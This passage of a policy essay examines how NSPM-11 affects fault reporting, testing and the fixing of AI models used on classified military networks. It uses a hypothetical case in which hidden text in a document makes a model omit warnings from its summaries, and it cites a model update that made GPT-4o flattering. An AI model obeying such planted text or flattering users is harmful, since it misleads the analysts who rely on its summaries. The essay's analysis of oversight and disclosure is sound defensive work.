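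The rule doesn't stop a developer from monitoring how its model is used. A company would comply if its cleared staff read every conversation but couldn't change anything. NSPM-11 also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them as needed, but it doesn't specify who should do the monitoring. Anthropic's lack of visibility therefore comes from how the Pentagon deployed Claude, and NSPM-11 would allow a different arrangement.

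The memorandum says little about what happens after an AI system malfunctions. It defines "AI incident response" as including the detection, analysis and repair of malfunctions, but none of its published instructions uses the term. A classified annex, due by September 3, may use it. By the same date, officials had to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. If that policy requires agencies to report faults to developers, it could do more for feedback than the memorandum.

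### A safety fix that waits for approval

Suppose public users discover that hidden text in a document can make a model leave warnings out of its summary. The developer adds a filter to the public service the next day and has a corrected model two weeks later. Making the same correction in the defense version takes another two weeks, and testing, approval and installation on the classified network take six more. Analysts there use the faulty model for ten weeks after the discovery. If they come across five affected documents a week, they get about 50 summaries with missing warnings.

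NSPM-11 causes little of this delay on a network like the one that ran Claude Gov, because Anthropic couldn't reach the model anyway and the Pentagon already tested each new version before approving it. The rule matters more for a service like OpenAI's, where the developer might otherwise have updated the classified filter on Tuesday too. If approval takes three weeks, the rule leads to about 15 bad summaries.

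Those 15 summaries may be a reasonable burden. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas remarked in the May hearing on Anthropic's designation that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". A new version can fix one fault and introduce another, so the Pentagon can't rely on its approval of the old one. The government's lawyer told the court that the main issue was trust in Anthropic, but the Pentagon has reason to require approval of changes even from a company it trusts. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025 both followed updates by companies that meant no harm. Both companies withdrew their updates within a week, so a one-week wait would have kept them out of a military system.

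A much longer wait adds little protection of this kind. If public use exposes half of an update's remaining faults each week, one week exposes 50% of them and four weeks expose 94%. The eighth week exposes only another 0.4%, but analysts get as many bad summaries in that week as in the first. If the update is for a custom model that the public doesn't use, waiting doesn't help at all, and only tests can protect the agency.

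An agency could shorten the wait for the safest changes by approving them in advance. It might allow any filter that adds a warning to an answer without blocking it, as long as government staff can switch the filter off. NSPM-11 requires knowledge and approval, but not a separate decision on each change. Some protections need no approval. For example, the developer could tell the agency about the hidden text on Tuesday, and the agency could warn its analysts to read the original documents until the fix arrives.

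### What government tests can replace

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests some models before release so that developers can fix the flaws it finds before anyone depends on the models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* similarly describes the voluntary reviews under the June executive order as a way to fix flaws in time.

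For some dangers, these tests are better than public feedback. Evaluators often get a version of the model with weakened safeguards, so they can see what an attacker could do after getting past them. Evaluators with security clearances can also compare the model's answers with secret information about weapons or hacking methods, which the public can't and shouldn't do.

Testing a version with weakened safeguards shows little about how the finished product handles ordinary requests. The test version may refuse less often, and the product's filters or instructions may have faults that the test version lacks. Defense agencies may also receive custom models, and it is unclear whether CAISI tests any of them.

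The Pentagon's own tests come closer to actual use. According to the California court, the cloud provider and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with those people give. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, which makes them more independent, but Anthropic can still learn from the results because it responds to the Pentagon's comments.

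Even a perfect test score leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model fails with probability *p* on each prompt, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still fail once in 1,000 conversations. On a network with 200,000 conversations a week, that would be 200 failures a week. To be similarly confident of less than one failure a week, the Pentagon would need about 600,000 tests without a failure, using prompts that resemble what analysts ask.

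The classified network could supply those prompts. Before approving a new model, the Pentagon could use real conversations from the network to forecast the model's faults, as OpenAI's researchers did with ChatGPT conversations. At 200,000 conversations a week, the Pentagon would have 600,000 after three weeks. Everything could stay on the network except the number of failures and some invented examples, which is all the developer would need.

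This would be the best substitute for public feedback on how a model handles classified work, because the public never produces such conversations. It would still miss faults nobody had thought to look for, and it would use computing power that secure facilities may not have to spare. NSPM-11 requires standard testing methods, including some for the "sustainment" of high-security AI systems. That word suggests testing should continue after a model enters service, so repeated checks of this kind would fit the policy.

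### Outside assessors, inspectors general and Congress

Anthropic and OpenAI began embedding outside evaluators in their companies in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in November, covers four organizations, each working within an agreed scope.

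It is unclear whether either arrangement includes models made for government. Even if Anthropic's does, the assessors would not see much of the military's use of Claude, because the company's own employees can't see it. But before delivery, an assessor could give Claude Gov and the public model the same unclassified questions and publish how often their answers differ. That would help check Anthropic's statement that both went through equally rigorous safety testing, without revealing anything about any mission.

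Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can see classified use that the companies' assessors can't. The Pentagon and the NSA each have an inspector general, whose staff can hold clearances, demand records and interview analysts. Federal law allows the Secretary of Defense to stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect operational plans or intelligence, but the Secretary must give Congress the reasons.

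Inspectors are unlikely to be the first to find a fault. Their investigations often take many months, by which time the agency may have replaced the model, and they can examine only the records the agency kept. They are better suited to checking whether the agency has a working system for reporting faults. They could take 50 complaints from analysts and find out how many reached the developer, how long this took, and whether a fix came back. If only three had reached the developer, Congress would have a good reason to step in, even if none of the faults had done any harm.

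The congressional intelligence and armed services committees can receive classified briefings, and any member of Congress can ask questions in public. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI under NSPM-11 leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. But lawmakers mostly learn what agencies choose, or are legally required, to tell them. Under NSPM-11, an agency that wants to keep working with a company despite the rule on ending contracts can grant a waiver of up to a year, for purposes that include testing. The agency has to report the waiver to two White House advisers, and the memorandum doesn't mention Congress.

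Inspectors and lawmakers cannot repair a model, so their findings help only if the agency shares them with the developer, voluntarily or because the law requires it. A short annual report to the committees would be a modest start. For each model on a classified network, it could state how many faults users reported, how many the agency passed to the developer, and the average time until a fix was in use.

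### Publishing faults without exposing missions

Some faults are unrelated to the mission in which they appeared. An agency could disclose that a model invents a quotation in three of every 1,000 summaries of documents over 100 pages long while revealing almost nothing about the agency's work to an adversary. But an adversary would learn how to hide missile launchers from a report that the model fails to recognize a certain launcher under snow.

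The invented documents that engineers send to a training team could help show whether a fault depends on secret material. If a made-up report about two farms causes the same fault as the secret report, it probably doesn't. The agency could then publish the farm example and keep the original secret. If only real intelligence causes the fault, the agency should keep the example secret and show it to the developer's cleared staff.

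The timing of publication matters for faults that an enemy could exploit. Anyone can reproduce the hidden-text trick with a harmless document, but publishing it while analysts still have the faulty model would invite attacks on them. Agencies could follow the practice for software flaws and publish after a fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The deadline would need an exception for networks still waiting for the fix, or a slow approval process would leave them exposed. The exception would also need a limit, or an agency could avoid publishing by never approving the fix.

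If one command's fault reports triple in a week, an observer might guess from the count alone that it is preparing an operation. Combining reports from several agencies and publishing them quarterly would hide most such patterns.

Publishing the faults that government users find would also benefit the public, because a government model often shares much of its training with a public one. An analyst who reads 100-page documents all day may notice invented quotations long before an ordinary user does. The Pentagon could make publication a condition of its contracts, as it did with "any lawful use", though developers might object that published faults would embarrass them in front of customers.
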